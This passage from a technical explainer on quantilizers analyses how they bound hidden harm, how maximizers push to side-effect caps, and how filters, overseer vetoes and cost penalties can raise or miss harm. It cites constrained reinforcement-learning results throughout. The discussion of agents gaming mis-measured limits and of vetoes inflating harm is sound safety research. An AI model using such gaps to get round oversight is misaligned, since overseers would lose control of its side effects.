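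The two ceilings are equal whenever the harmful plans have a total base probability of at most q. If harm is more widespread, the CVaR ceiling is lower. For example, if every plan does 1 unit of harm, a 0.1-quantilizer has an allowance of 10 units but can only do 1, so the share spent is 0.1 regardless of the scores. In the four-plan example, the third plan has a base probability of 35% and does 4 units of harm, more than any other plan, so it fills the worst 10% by itself. The CVaR ceiling is therefore 4 units, while the allowance is 16.

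To use the CVaR ceiling, designers need to know how often people cause losses of each size, but not which plans cause them or how those plans score. An insurer's claims record might be enough. At small q, however, the estimate depends on very few cases, since a record of 1,000 losses has only ten in its worst 1%. The ceiling also applies only to the harm in the record, unlike the allowance.

### Plotting harm against score

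Each plan can be plotted as a point on a graph, with its proxy score on one axis and its hidden harm on the other. In the case most favorable to quantilizers, a large group of plans has mediocre scores and does little harm, a smaller group has better scores and still does little harm, and a much smaller group has the highest scores and does a lot of harm. A maximizer picks the plan with the highest score, which is in the third group. A quantilizer can draw mostly from the second group if q is neither too large nor too small.

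Suppose that, of 1,000 plans, 900 score 0 and 90 score 50, and none of these are harmful. The other ten score 60 and do 100 units of harm each. A plan's true value is its score minus its harm.

| q | Average score | Expected harm | Expected true value | Share spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 1 | 4.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10.2 | 2 | 8.2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 10 | 41 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 60 | 100 | −40 | 1 |
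| 0.005 | 60 | 100 | −40 | 0.5 |

At q = 0.5, the quantilizer draws too many mediocre plans. At q = 0.1, it usually draws a good one, and at q = 0.01, every plan it can draw is harmful. *Embedded Agency* describes the risk level as a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it up, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In this example, the average score keeps rising as q falls from 1 to 0.01, but the true value drops from 41 to −40 in the last step.

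The share of the allowance spent does not distinguish the good choice of q from the bad ones. It is 1 at q = 0.1, where the quantilizer works best, and falls to 0.5 only at q = 0.005, where every draw is harmful. The share can never rise as q shrinks, because a smaller top group cannot contain more of the harm. But the allowance grows as q shrinks, so a lower share may still mean more harm.

The share also depends on the harm that ordinary plans do. If each of the 990 previously harmless plans does 5 units of harm, the base harm rises to 5.95 units and the allowance at q = 0.1 rises to 59.5. The quantilizer's expected harm rises from 10 to 14.5 units, but its share of the allowance falls to about 24% because the added harm from ordinary plans raises the allowance by more.

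In the least favorable case, the only way to get a high score is to do a lot of harm. If the 100 best-scoring plans each do 100 units of harm and the other 900 do none, the base harm is 10 units. A 0.1-quantilizer has an expected true value of −49, compared with −4.9 for an agent that copies people. Other values of q also give a loss, and none does better than copying. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer uses its whole harm allowance, as it did in the favorable case. The problem is the score itself, so randomizing among the highest-scoring plans can't fix it.

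If the danger lies in the extreme tail, designers could exclude it by having the quantilizer draw from the top tenth of plans except for the top hundredth. In the favorable picture, it would then draw only from the 90 harmless plans that score 50, for a true value of 50. But each of these plans becomes about 11.1 times as likely as under the base distribution, so the ceiling on expected harm rises from 10 units to 11.1. The agent also loses access to the best-scoring plans. Excluding the tail makes sense only if the designers have reason to think that it is worse than the plans just below it.

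Another variant draws from all plans that score within some percentage of the top score. This avoids mediocre plans, but the result is sensitive to the percentage. In the favorable picture, a 20% margin lets in 100 plans, 90 good and ten harmful, while a 10% margin lets in only the ten harmful ones. The variant also sets no fixed cap on how much more likely a plan can become than under the base distribution. Each permitted plan becomes 10 times as likely with the 20% margin and 100 times as likely with the 10% margin.

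Designers could also change the task so that a safe plan can get the top score. For example, they could ask for one paperclip, give no credit for a second, and leave steel and simple tools within reach. If there is one safe way to make the paperclip, there are probably many similar ones. In the numerical example, capping the score at 50 would tie the ten harmful plans with the 90 good ones. A 0.01-quantilizer that divides ties in proportion to base probability would then do 10 units of expected harm instead of 100, and the share of its harm allowance that it uses would fall from 1 to 0.1. A quantilizer whose tie rule happened to list the harmful plans first would still do 100.

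### The objection that a quantilizer is a weak maximizer

One skeptical argument is that quantilizers are just maximizers with a limited number of bits of choice. Choosing among 2^n equally likely options takes n bits, so selecting the top fraction q of a distribution takes log₂(1/q) bits. That is about 3.3 bits at q = 0.1, 6.6 bits at q = 0.01 and 20 bits at q = one in a million.

To see why the two might be equivalent, suppose a maximizer may use only plans that take at most n bits to describe. If the base distribution consists of random strings, with shorter descriptions more likely, even the best of these plans has a base probability of roughly 2^−n. A quantilizer with q a little below that will do at least as well. Conversely, in a long list of random samples from the base distribution, a plan from the top 2^−n should appear within a small multiple of 2^n entries. A maximizer needs only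 about n bits to specify that plan's position in the list. Each agent can therefore match the other's score with a few extra bits. The skeptic concludes that quantilizers are no better than maximizers with restricted output, an approach that safety researchers had already found unsatisfactory.

The arithmetic is right, but the harm allowance already reflects it. With b bits of selection, 1/q is 2^b and the allowance is k × 2^b, so each extra bit doubles it. The protection comes from limiting selection, so the existence of that limit doesn't refute the guarantee.

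The number of bits means little unless the base distribution is known. Suppose people steering a robot by joystick manage to make coffee half the time. If the score ranks successes above failures, a 0.25-quantilizer of their attempts always succeeds, with only 2 bits of selection. If the base distribution were random motor commands instead, 2 bits of selection would only make the robot twitch. Making coffee would then require an extremely small q, and the harm allowance would be correspondingly large. The argument about short descriptions applies much better to random commands than to a base distribution built from human behavior.

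In practice, an agent might quantilize by drawing several samples from the base distribution and returning the best, as *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes. This connects quantilizing more closely to maximizing, because the agent picks the best option from a random sample. With N samples, a plan's chance of being drawn is at most N times its base probability, so the expected harm is at most N × k. If the ten best-scoring of 1,000 plans do 100 units of harm each, the best of 10 samples does 9.6 units of expected harm, compared with 10 for the corresponding quantilizer at q = 0.1. The best of 100 samples does 63, compared with 100 for the quantilizer at q = 0.01.

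This protection comes from sampling the options from the trusted base distribution, not from having few of them. A maximizer with a fixed list of 100 plans also has only 6.6 bits of choice, but if the highest-scoring plan is disastrous, the maximizer picks it every time. Even if the list was drawn from the base distribution, the limit doesn't hold once the list is fixed, because it applies to the average over possible lists and the designers may have drawn a bad one.

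The objection is more serious for tasks that people can hardly do. If only one in a billion human plans would cure a disease, finding one takes about 30 bits of selection, and the allowance is a billion times the base harm. The actual harm could still be small if most of the harm people do comes from plans that score badly. But a guarantee this loose would be almost worthless, and the designers would need some other reason to believe that the best-scoring plans were safe.

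## Maximizers and quantilizers under a cap on side effects

Designers can cap a side effect if they can measure it. A maximizer and a quantilizer under the same cap can cause very different amounts of the permitted side effect.

### Why a maximizer runs up to a cap

Suppose that a plan with s units of side effect scores 10√s, and that the cap is 4 units. The score rises with s, so a maximizer chooses s = 4 and scores 20. There the score is rising at 5/√s, or 2.5 points per unit. Economists call this rate the shadow price of the cap. It is how fast the agent's score would rise if the designers relaxed the cap slightly. The table gives the calculation for other caps.

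| Cap | Side effect chosen | Score | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 30 | 1.67 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 1 |

The shadow price falls as the cap rises but never reaches zero, so this maximizer uses the whole cap, however high it is. This boundary-seeking doesn't require the agent to value the side effect for its own sake.

A maximizer stays below the cap if its best plan has fewer side effects than the cap allows. Suppose each unit of side effect also lowers the score by 5 points, perhaps because large trades move the price against the trader. The score is then 10√s − 5s, which peaks at s = 1. The maximizer stops there whether the cap is 4 units or 400, so the shadow price is zero.

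Complementary slackness is the general rule that the shadow price can be above zero only if the agent uses the whole cap. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) applies it to an agent that learns under a cost limit. When the average learning step does not change the agent's price on cost, the expected cost is within the limit, and the price is positive only if the expected cost equals the limit.

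Gaps between the available plans can also keep a maximizer below the cap. If the only plans have 3 and 6 units of side effect, a maximizer under a cap of 4 picks the 3-unit plan and leaves one unit unused, because no permitted plan uses it.

### Limits on the average

Most of the experimental evidence comes from constrained reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The constrained version also measures something undesirable, such as time spent near obstacles, and usually limits how much of it the agent's policy, or rule for choosing actions, produces on average. A side-effect cap is stricter because it applies to every plan.

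Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if every policy with the highest possible reward breaks the limit, then every best policy within the limit reaches it exactly.

The two plans above show how the proof works. The 3-unit plan scores 17.3 and the 6-unit plan scores 24.5. Always taking the 3-unit plan leaves one unit of the allowed average unused. Taking the 6-unit plan one-third of the time brings the average side effect to exactly 4 units and raises the average score to 19.7, so always taking the 3-unit plan is not the best policy. The same argument works against any policy that leaves part of the budget unused, because mixing in a little of the unrestricted best policy raises the reward and still fits the budget.

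The improved policy exceeds 4 units a third of the time, which a cap on each plan would forbid. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a car that can take two routes. The first route has a lower average cost but a greater chance of a very high cost, so an agent with a limit on average cost may choose it. As a remedy, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes converting the remaining budget into a threshold that each action must meet.

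One simulated car task in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), with a cost budget of 25, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Two variants that limited the mean cost had average costs of 20.5 and 26.6. They went over budget in 35% and 44% of runs, and those runs had average costs of about 47 and 53. Two other variants, which did not use the mean, had average costs of 9.4 and 2.0 and went over budget in 13% and 1% of runs. Their rewards were lower, at 11.3 and 10.6, compared with 12.0 and 13.5 for the variants that limited the mean.

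### How close trained agents come to the limit

Researchers often train these agents with a Lagrangian method, which multiplies the cost by an adjustable weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls, but never below zero, while the average cost is below it. If an agent could get no more reward by raising its cost to the limit, the weight would fall to zero and the cost would stay below the limit. A final cost close to the limit therefore suggests that extra cost was still increasing the reward.

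*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) reports final costs for six simulated robot tasks. Three involve walking or running under a speed limit, and the other three involve moving around obstacles. One agent learned from the true costs, while two others inferred the costs from judgments about which of two runs was safer. The table gives averages over five training runs.

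| Task | Limit | True costs | Inferred costs, usually too low | Inferred costs, probably too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 5.58 | 3.26 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 | 4.91 | 3.66 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 5.89 | 4.05 |
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 8.20 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 20.05 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 4.26 |

Averaged over runs, the agent with the true costs used between 96% and 104% of its budget on every task. The spread between runs was sometimes large (±1.93 on Humanoid, where the budget was 5).

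The other two columns show what happens when the measurement is wrong. Li and colleagues attribute the overshoots in the fourth column to a cost model that underestimates rare, high-cost runs. On the Goal task, the true cost was 35% over the limit. They think the agent in the last column probably overestimated its costs. Both agents appear to have met the limit by their own estimates, so a maximizer's real side effects depend on how accurately they are measured.

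Changing the limit tests this more directly. In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026), a program repeatedly chooses a controller for a simulated quadrotor drone, subject to a budget for average overshoot. A program that ignored the budget would overshoot by about 2.0 cm on average, and the lowest achievable average is about 0.44 cm. With budgets of 1, 1.5 and 2 cm, the average overshoot settled at the budget within a few thousand rounds. Raising the budget above 2.0 cm would make no difference, since the program wouldn't use the extra allowance. In the paper's building-control task, the unrestricted program causes about 34.9 kelvin-hours of discomfort a day, so any budget below that restricts it.

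How often a limit restricts an agent depends on the task. *CRAX* (2026) tests learning agents in eight simulated environments, each at three levels, with a cost limit of 25. An agent that ignored costs stayed under the limit in two environments at the first level, one at the second and none at the third. In one environment at each of the first two levels, it had the highest reward of any agent that met the limit. These look like cases where a good plan already met the limit.

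There is also some evidence from language models. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a model to be helpful, subject to a limit on measured harmful content. When the limit was looser, the model scored higher on helpfulness and lower on harmlessness. We would expect this if the limit had a positive shadow price over the range tested.

Not every trained agent reaches its cost limit. On a navigation task, Fan and colleagues found that two existing methods, CRPO and ESPO, settled well below the limit and earned less reward than their own method, which finished close to it. At each step, their method improves the reward in a direction that leaves the cost roughly unchanged, and also pushes the cost toward the limit from whichever side it is on. Fan and colleagues treat unused budget as lost reward, which is correct when cost and reward rise together,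 but their method pushes toward the limit even when they don't. For a score like 10√s − 5s, where the best plan lies inside the cap, this push would add side effects and lower the score.

Agents can also overshoot the limit. During training, the Lagrangian method tends to swing back and forth across it, because the penalty weight depends on accumulated past violations and so responds late. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) also adjusts the weight for the current violation and for how fast the constrained quantity is changing. It tested this remedy on Safety Gym, an early benchmark for this kind of learning that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in 2019. *GUARD* (2023) nevertheless found Lagrangian methods the safest of the types it compared, while methods based on constrained policy optimization kept rewards high but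 were less safe. The swings remain a problem, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that a further correction reduced violations by up to 74%.

The evidence supports the theory fairly well for agents that optimize effectively under a cap that restricts them. Almost all of it comes from simulations in which side effects were easy to measure. Agents that optimize less effectively may stop short of the cap or exceed it.

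### A quantilizer under the same cap

To put a quantilizer under a side-effect cap, the designers remove every plan above the cap from the base distribution and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The quantilizer then draws from the top q of what is left. (The calculations for quantilizers from here on follow from the definitions and are not published results.)

The probability cap applies to any group of plans, including those that use more than 95% of the side-effect budget. If a plan drawn from the capped base distribution has probability B of being in that group, the quantilizer chooses one with probability at most B/q. For a 0.1-quantilizer, that probability is at most 1% when B is 1 in 1,000, but it could be as high as 50% when B is 1 in 20.

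Among plans in the top q, a higher score doesn't make a quantilizer more likely to choose a plan, so it has no reason to prefer plans with side effects closer to the cap. But a plan needs a high score to be in the top q. If plans with larger side effects tend to score higher, the quantilizer will choose them more often than sampling from the whole base distribution would.

For example, suppose the plans in the base distribution are spread evenly from no side effect up to the cap, and q is 0.1.

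| Relation between score and side effect | Quantilizer's mean use of the budget | Its chance of using the last 5% | Maximizer's mean use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score rises strictly with side effect | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| No relation | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Score falls strictly with side effect | 5% | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, the top tenth of plans use between 90% and 100% of the budget, with a mean of 95%. Half of them use more than 95%, and that share is exactly the limit B/q. The quantilizer is hardly more cautious than the maximizer here, even though it isn't boundary-seeking.

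The two agents do respond differently to a higher cap. Suppose the cap is 100 units and people's plans range evenly from 0 to 100. The designers then raise the cap to 200, but people keep planning as before. A maximizer that can devise its own plans moves to 200 if the score keeps rising with use. The quantilizer's mean use stays at 95 units, because no plan in the base distribution uses more than 100.

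### When score and side effect are partly related

A more typical case lies between the first two rows. Suppose people's plans use 50 units on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the cap is 100. Score and use follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, so high-scoring plans tend to use more, with many exceptions. The cap is five standard deviations above the plans' mean use, so it rules out almost none of them.

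The mean use among the top q of plans is

50 + 0.5 × 10 × h(q),

where h(q) is the average score of the top q, in standard deviations above the overall average. For a normal distribution, h(q) is the height of the bell curve at the cut, divided by q. The last column of the table applies the limit B/q to plans that use between 95 and 100 units, which people choose about 3 times in a million.

| q | h(q) | Mean use | Highest possible chance of using 95 to 100 units |
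|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 | 3 in a million |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 54.0 | 6 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 58.8 | 31 in a million |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 63.3 | 310 in a million |

Mean use rises slowly as q shrinks. Even a quantilizer that drew from the top millionth of plans would average only about 75 units. If we count each unit of side effect as a unit of harm, the base harm is 50 units and the harm allowance at q = 0.1 is 500, five times the cap. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 uses about 12% of that allowance.

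The correlation matters about as much as the quantile. At q = 0.1, mean use is 41.2 units with a correlation of −0.5, 50 with no correlation, 58.8 with a correlation of 0.5 and 67.5 with a correlation of 1. Designers who can measure the side effect can estimate this correlation from a record of past plans before they run the agent.

The normal distribution favors the quantilizer because few plans come near the cap. If a small group of plans used nearly the whole budget and also had the highest scores, a quantilizer with a small q would select mostly from that group. The limit B/q would still hold, but the formula for mean use would no longer apply.

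A maximizer that chooses from a fixed list doesn't necessarily reach the cap either. If the list contains 1,000 plans drawn from this distribution, the top-scoring one uses about 66 units on average, because its high score is partly due to things other than the side effect. The maximizer is more likely to reach the cap when it can adjust its plans, since it can take the best plan on the list and increase the side effect up to the cap as long as the score keeps rising. The learners in the previous experiments could adjust in this way because training changed their policies step by step.

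### When people already use the whole budget

The calculations above assume that people rarely approach the cap, but in some settings they do so routinely. For example, a department that loses any money left at the end of the year has a reason to spend it, even on things of little value. The reason is stronger if its manager fears that underspending will lead to a smaller budget next year.

A quantilizer built on the plans of such departments would also tend to use nearly all of the budget. If 60% of the plans use the last 5% of the budget, the limit B/q is 100% for any q of 0.6 or below. Even if the score is unrelated to spending, the quantilizer will land in the last 5% about 60% of the time, so it will look like a maximizer that seeks the boundary although it is only reproducing what people do.

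The habit also makes the quantilizer sensitive to the cap in the long run. If people cause side effects as large as the cap allows, raising the cap will eventually increase the side effects in the records, and a quantilizer based on the updated records will tend to cause larger ones too.

The same problem would arise if designers took the base distribution from the records of a constrained maximizer. The agent that Li and colleagues trained on the true costs used about 96% to 104% of its budget, and quantilizing over its behavior would do little to lower that share. Designers who want a more cautious base distribution need plans from people who had no reason to use up their budget, such as people in departments that can carry unspent money forward.

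### Filters and vetoes

A side-effect cap is one kind of filter, since it removes plans before the quantilizer chooses. Designers might also filter out plans that break a law or fail an automated test. Filters reduce the harms they detect, but they weaken the quantilizer's guarantee against other harms.

Suppose the plans that pass a filter have a total base probability of α. Rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 divides each by α, and the quantilizer then multiplies each by at most 1/q. A plan can therefore become up to 1/(αq) times as likely as it was originally, so the ceiling on harm that the filter misses rises from k/q to k/(αq). With q = 0.1, a filter that keeps half the base distribution raises the ceiling from 10 times the base harm to 20 times, and one that keeps a tenth raises it to 100 times.

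Expected harm can reach this ceiling. In the earlier case where the ten best-scoring of 1,000 plans did 100 units of harm each, a 0.1-quantilizer did 10 units of expected harm. Now suppose a filter removes 500 plans but misses all ten harmful ones. The quantilizer then draws from the top tenth of the remaining 500, or 50 plans, so its expected harm is 20 units.

Designers can avoid the increase by raising the quantile to q/α after filtering. In the example, they would draw from the top fifth of the 500 remaining plans, which is again 100 plans, and the expected harm would return to 10 units. This works as long as the filter keeps at least a fraction q of the base distribution.

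A filter can also lower the ceiling if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the plans. If it removes half the plans and 90% of the harm, the ceiling at q = 0.1 falls from 10 times the original base harm to twice that harm. When a filter raises the ceiling, the increase matters most for harms unrelated to what the filter tests. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a program that checks the format of a language model's answers. Failing the check shows that the format is wrong, but passing it is very little evidence that the answer is correct.

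Lowering the cap excludes an especially large share of plans when the people who make them are used to using all of it. If 90% of their plans use more than 95 units and the designers lower the cap from 100 to 80, at most a tenth of the base distribution remains. The measured side effect falls, but the upper bound on every other expected harm rises at least tenfold unless the designers also raise q.

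Vetoes after the draw can have a larger effect. Suppose an overseer rejects 90 of the quantilizer's top 100 plans, and the quantilizer keeps drawing until the overseer accepts one. Each of the remaining ten plans now has a probability of 1/10, which is 100 times its original probability. Even if the overseer would accept all 900 lower-ranked plans, this doesn't help, because the quantilizer never draws them. How much the vetoes raise these probabilities depends on the share of the quantilizer's draws that the overseer accepts.

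If the agent does nothing after a veto instead of drawing again, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. The original ceiling then holds, apart from any harm caused by doing nothing. But the agent in this example would be idle 90% of the time.

### Putting a price on the side effect

As well as capping a side effect, designers can subtract a penalty for it from the score. If the score is 10√s for s units of side effect and the penalty is λ points per unit, a maximizer chooses s = 25/λ², or the cap if that is lower. With a cap of 4 units, a penalty of 5 makes it use only 1 unit. With a penalty of 1, its best choice without the cap would be 25 units, so it uses all 4. The maximizer stays below the cap only if the penalty is higher than the cap's shadow price, which here is 2.5 points per unit.

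The Lagrangian method also sets a penalty per unit of side effects, but it lowers the penalty whenever the agent is under the cap. If extra side effects still raise the score, the agent then returns to the cap. Designers who want to reward an agent for causing fewer side effects than the cap allows need to keep the penalty fixed. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) keeps it fixed throughout training in a simple simulated cleaning task.

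An adjustable penalty weight can also go wrong if the agent can't meet the limit. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two Lagrangian learners controlled a building and had a target of zero discomfort. No policy could reach that target, because some episodes began with the building already outside the comfortable range. The penalty weight rose to its maximum of 100 in all ten runs, fifty times the largest fixed weight the study tested. These learners caused less discomfort than learners with that largest fixed weight, but used more energy.

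A penalty on use changes which plans are in a quantilizer's top q. In the normal example, let p be the number of standard deviations of score that the designers subtract for each standard deviation (10 units) of use. The table shows the effect at q = 0.1.

| Price p | Correlation of the priced score with use | Mean use | Mean original score, in standard deviations above the base average |
|---|---|---|---|
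| 0 | 0.50 | 58.8 | 1.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 54.9 | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50.0 | 1.52 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 41.2 | 0.88 |
| 2 | −0.87 | 34.8 | 0 |

With a penalty of p = 0.5 on side effects, the quantilizer uses no more of the side-effect budget than people do and keeps about 87% of its improvement in the original score. At p = 2, it uses much less of the budget than people do but scores no better than they do on average, so the selection only reduces the side effect.

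Unlike a filter, a penalty on measured side effects doesn't raise the bound on other harms, because the bound k/q holds however the agent ranks its plans. A penalty can still increase some unmeasured harm within that bound, if plans with smaller measured side effects cause more of it. For example, if the penalty applies only to trades on one exchange, the top-ranked plans may make the same trades on another.

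No penalty on cost, however large, helps with a harm that the agent's cost measure can't detect. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* describes a one-step problem in which the agent's learned cost model doesn't detect that an action is unsafe. The real cost stays above the limit, so the penalty rises without bound, but the agent gets no signal about what to change and its policy stays unsafe. A quantilizer with the same faulty model would also fail to penalize the unsafe action, but it could take it at most 1/q times as often as people do.

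## Choosing the quantile

A smaller q raises a quantilizer's expected score, but it also raises the bound on its expected harm. Designers can look for the q with the best worst-case result, or they can decide how much expected harm to accept and calculate q from that. Both methods need an estimate of the base harm k, which may be the hardest number to get.

### The guaranteed value

By the earlier bound, a quantilizer's expected true value (score minus hidden harm) is at least

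G(q) = M(q) − k/q,

where M(q) is the average score of the top q of the base distribution. This is the guaranteed value. It assumes that the quantilizer spends its whole harm allowance, so the actual expected value is often higher.

In the follow-up post with the paperclip factory, Taylor derives this from errors in the score. The designers know only that the score is off by at most k on average over the base distribution. An adversary picks the true values, within that limit, to make the agent do as badly as possible. The adversary never makes a plan better than its score, because that would use up part of the limit and help the agent. All the errors are therefore overestimates, which act as hidden harm. Taylor shows that the agent's best response is to quantilize for some q. If doing nothing is worth zero, the agent should act only when the guaranteed value is positive.

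Here k includes errors in both directions, so hidden benefits can't cancel hidden harms in the average. This avoids the earlier problem with hidden benefits, but it makes k larger. In the butterfly example, where half the plans did 1,000 units of good and half did 1,000 units of harm, k is 1,000 instead of zero.

Kosoy describes the same problem as a zero-sum game. The agent chooses a distribution over plans, an adversary chooses which plans do the harm, and the agent's payoff is its score minus the harm. The value of the game is the highest payoff the agent can guarantee. Kosoy also considers an agent that maximizes its score under a fixed limit on expected harm, and shows that the two problems are almost equivalent, since a solution to one also solves the other for a suitable limit or weight on harm.

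Kosoy mainly studies an agent that moves through a series of states, each with a reward and perhaps a hidden penalty. In that setting, the factor 1/q becomes the largest ratio between how often the agent is in a state and how often a trusted policy would be. The best policy is generally not a draw from a top fraction of states, because the agent can't freely choose how often it visits each state. But Kosoy proves that a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, so the problem isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

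### Finding the best q

The guaranteed value is a kind of average. Add up the scores of the top-q plans, weighted by their base probabilities, subtract k from the total, and divide by q. Adding one more plan to an average raises it if the plan's score is above the current average. So designers should keep lowering the cut as long as the next plan scores more than the current guaranteed value. At the best q, the cut-off score u equals the guaranteed value, and rearranging that condition gives

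Σ γ(a) max(U(a) − u, 0) = k.

The left side is the expected excess, the average amount by which a plan from the base distribution scores above u, counting plans below u as zero. The designers start with u at the top score, where the excess is zero, and lower it until the excess equals k. The base probability of the plans above u is then the best q, and u is the guaranteed value. (The rule follows from the formula for G(q), but the derivation and the worked figures in this section are calculations, not published results, except where a source is named.)

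When u reaches the lowest score on the list, the excess is the average score minus the lowest score. If k is at least that large, the best choice is q = 1, which means imitating people. This happens when the score varies little or when people do a lot of hidden harm.

At the other extreme, always taking the top plan gives the best guarantee only if k is at most the plan's base probability times its lead over the runner-up. With 1,000 equally likely plans and a base harm of 1 unit, the top plan would need a lead of at least 1,000 points. If plans vary continuously, k is positive and the average score is finite, the guaranteed value falls without limit as q approaches zero. If k is zero, no plan that people might choose does any harm, and the agent can safely take the best of them.

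An intermediate q is best when some fairly common plans score much better than the average. In the earlier list of 1,000 plans, 900 scored 0, 90 scored 50 and ten scored 60, and the base harm was 1 unit. For u between 0 and 50, the expected excess is 0.1 × (51 − u), which equals 1 at u = 41. The best q is therefore 0.1, with a guaranteed value of 41. This q was also the best in the earlier table, but applying the rule doesn't require knowing which plans were harmful.

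The rule can be much too cautious. In the variant where the other 990 plans each did 5 units of harm, the base harm was 5.95 units, which is more than the 5.1-point gap between the average score and the lowest. The rule then gives q = 1 and a guaranteed value of −0.85, so an agent with the option of doing nothing would take it. Yet a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected true value of 36.5. The rule does not select q = 0.1 because it allows for all the harm being in the top-scoring plans. Designers who know how often people cause harms of each size can replace k/q with the CVaR ceiling, which is 14.5 units at q = 0.1, and would then choose q = 0.1.

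### An example with evenly spread scores

Suppose scores under the base distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and k = 0.005. The top fraction q of plans has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed value is 1 − q/2 − 0.005/q. The expected excess above u is (1 − u)²/2, which equals 0.005 at u = 0.9. A tenth of plans score above 0.9, so the best q is 0.1, with a guaranteed value of 0.90.

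| q | Average score | Harm allowance | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.1 | 0.875 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |

Doubling or halving q from its best value lowers the guarantee by only 0.025. At q = 0.01, the guarantee is no better than for an agent that copies people, even though the average score is nearly twice as high. At q = 0.005, the guarantee is slightly below zero.

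For any k up to 0.5, the best q in this example is √(2k) and the guaranteed value is 1 − √(2k). Because of the square root, an estimate of k that is four times the true value makes q only twice the best value. The next table shows what happens if the designers choose q = 0.1 because they believe k is 0.005, but the true k is different.

| True k | Guaranteed value at q = 0.1 | Best q | Guaranteed value at the best q |
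|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.0005 | 0.945 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | −4.05 | 1 | 0 |

If the designers overestimate k by a factor of 100, they lose 0.04 of guaranteed value, but if they underestimate it by the same factor, they lose 4.05, several times the whole range of scores. When the estimate is uncertain, it therefore makes sense to use a value of k near the top of the plausible range.

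### When harm has an upper limit

The guarantee for small q is so poor because the formula puts no limit on the harm a single plan can do. If the designers know that no plan can do more than h units of harm, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most k/q or h, whichever is smaller. Once k/q has reached h, lowering q further raises the score without raising the bound on harm, so the designers might as well use a maximizer, which guarantees the top score minus h.

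In the example with evenly spread scores, a maximizer guarantees 1 − h and the best quantilizer guarantees 0.90, so the maximizer is better if h is below 0.1. With h = 0.05 it guarantees 0.95. With h = 0.5 it guarantees only 0.5, and the quantilizer is much the better choice. When even the worst harm is small compared with the differences in score, giving up score to avoid it is a bad bargain. (Carey's theorems for limited harm, covered earlier, also allow unlimited hidden benefits.)

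The limit has to hold for every plan the agent could choose, including plans that nobody has tried. Such a limit is reasonable for a program that bids in online auctions from a prepaid account of $100, if the only concern is the owner's money. It is hard to see what limit would apply to an agent trading on a stock market, where a crash would also harm other people.

### Working back from a harm budget

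Designers may prefer to set a limit on expected harm and work out q from that. If the limit is H, k/q must be at most H, so q must be at least k/H. With a base harm k of 1 unit and a limit of 10, the smallest permitted q is 0.1. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, the same formula applies to probabilities. If people cause a crash one time in 10,000 and the designers will accept one in 1,000, q must be at least 0.1. If k is more than H, no q meets the limit, because even copying people does too much expected harm.

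The expected score rises or stays the same as q falls, so an operator who cares about the score will choose the smallest permitted q. The harm allowance then equals the budget exactly. A maximizer under a side-effect cap similarly tends to push to the limit, but here the operator does so, and the agent itself has no such tendency. If harm is unrelated to the score, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is only a tenth of the budget, even though its allowance equals the whole budget.

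The choice of budget also implies how much average score the designers would give up to reduce expected harm. In the example with evenly spread scores, the last column of this table shows how fast the average score would rise if the designers increased the budget slightly.

| Budget H | Smallest permitted q | Average score | Guaranteed value | Score gained per extra unit of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
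| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 25 |
| 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.875 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.495 | 0.01 |

In the guaranteed value, one unit of harm cancels one point of score, so the value is highest where the last column is 1. A budget of 0.01 makes sense only for designers who think a unit of harm is about 25 times as bad as a point of score is good. With a budget of 0.5, the operator accepts an extra unit of possible harm for a hundredth of a point, which few designers would agree to if asked directly.

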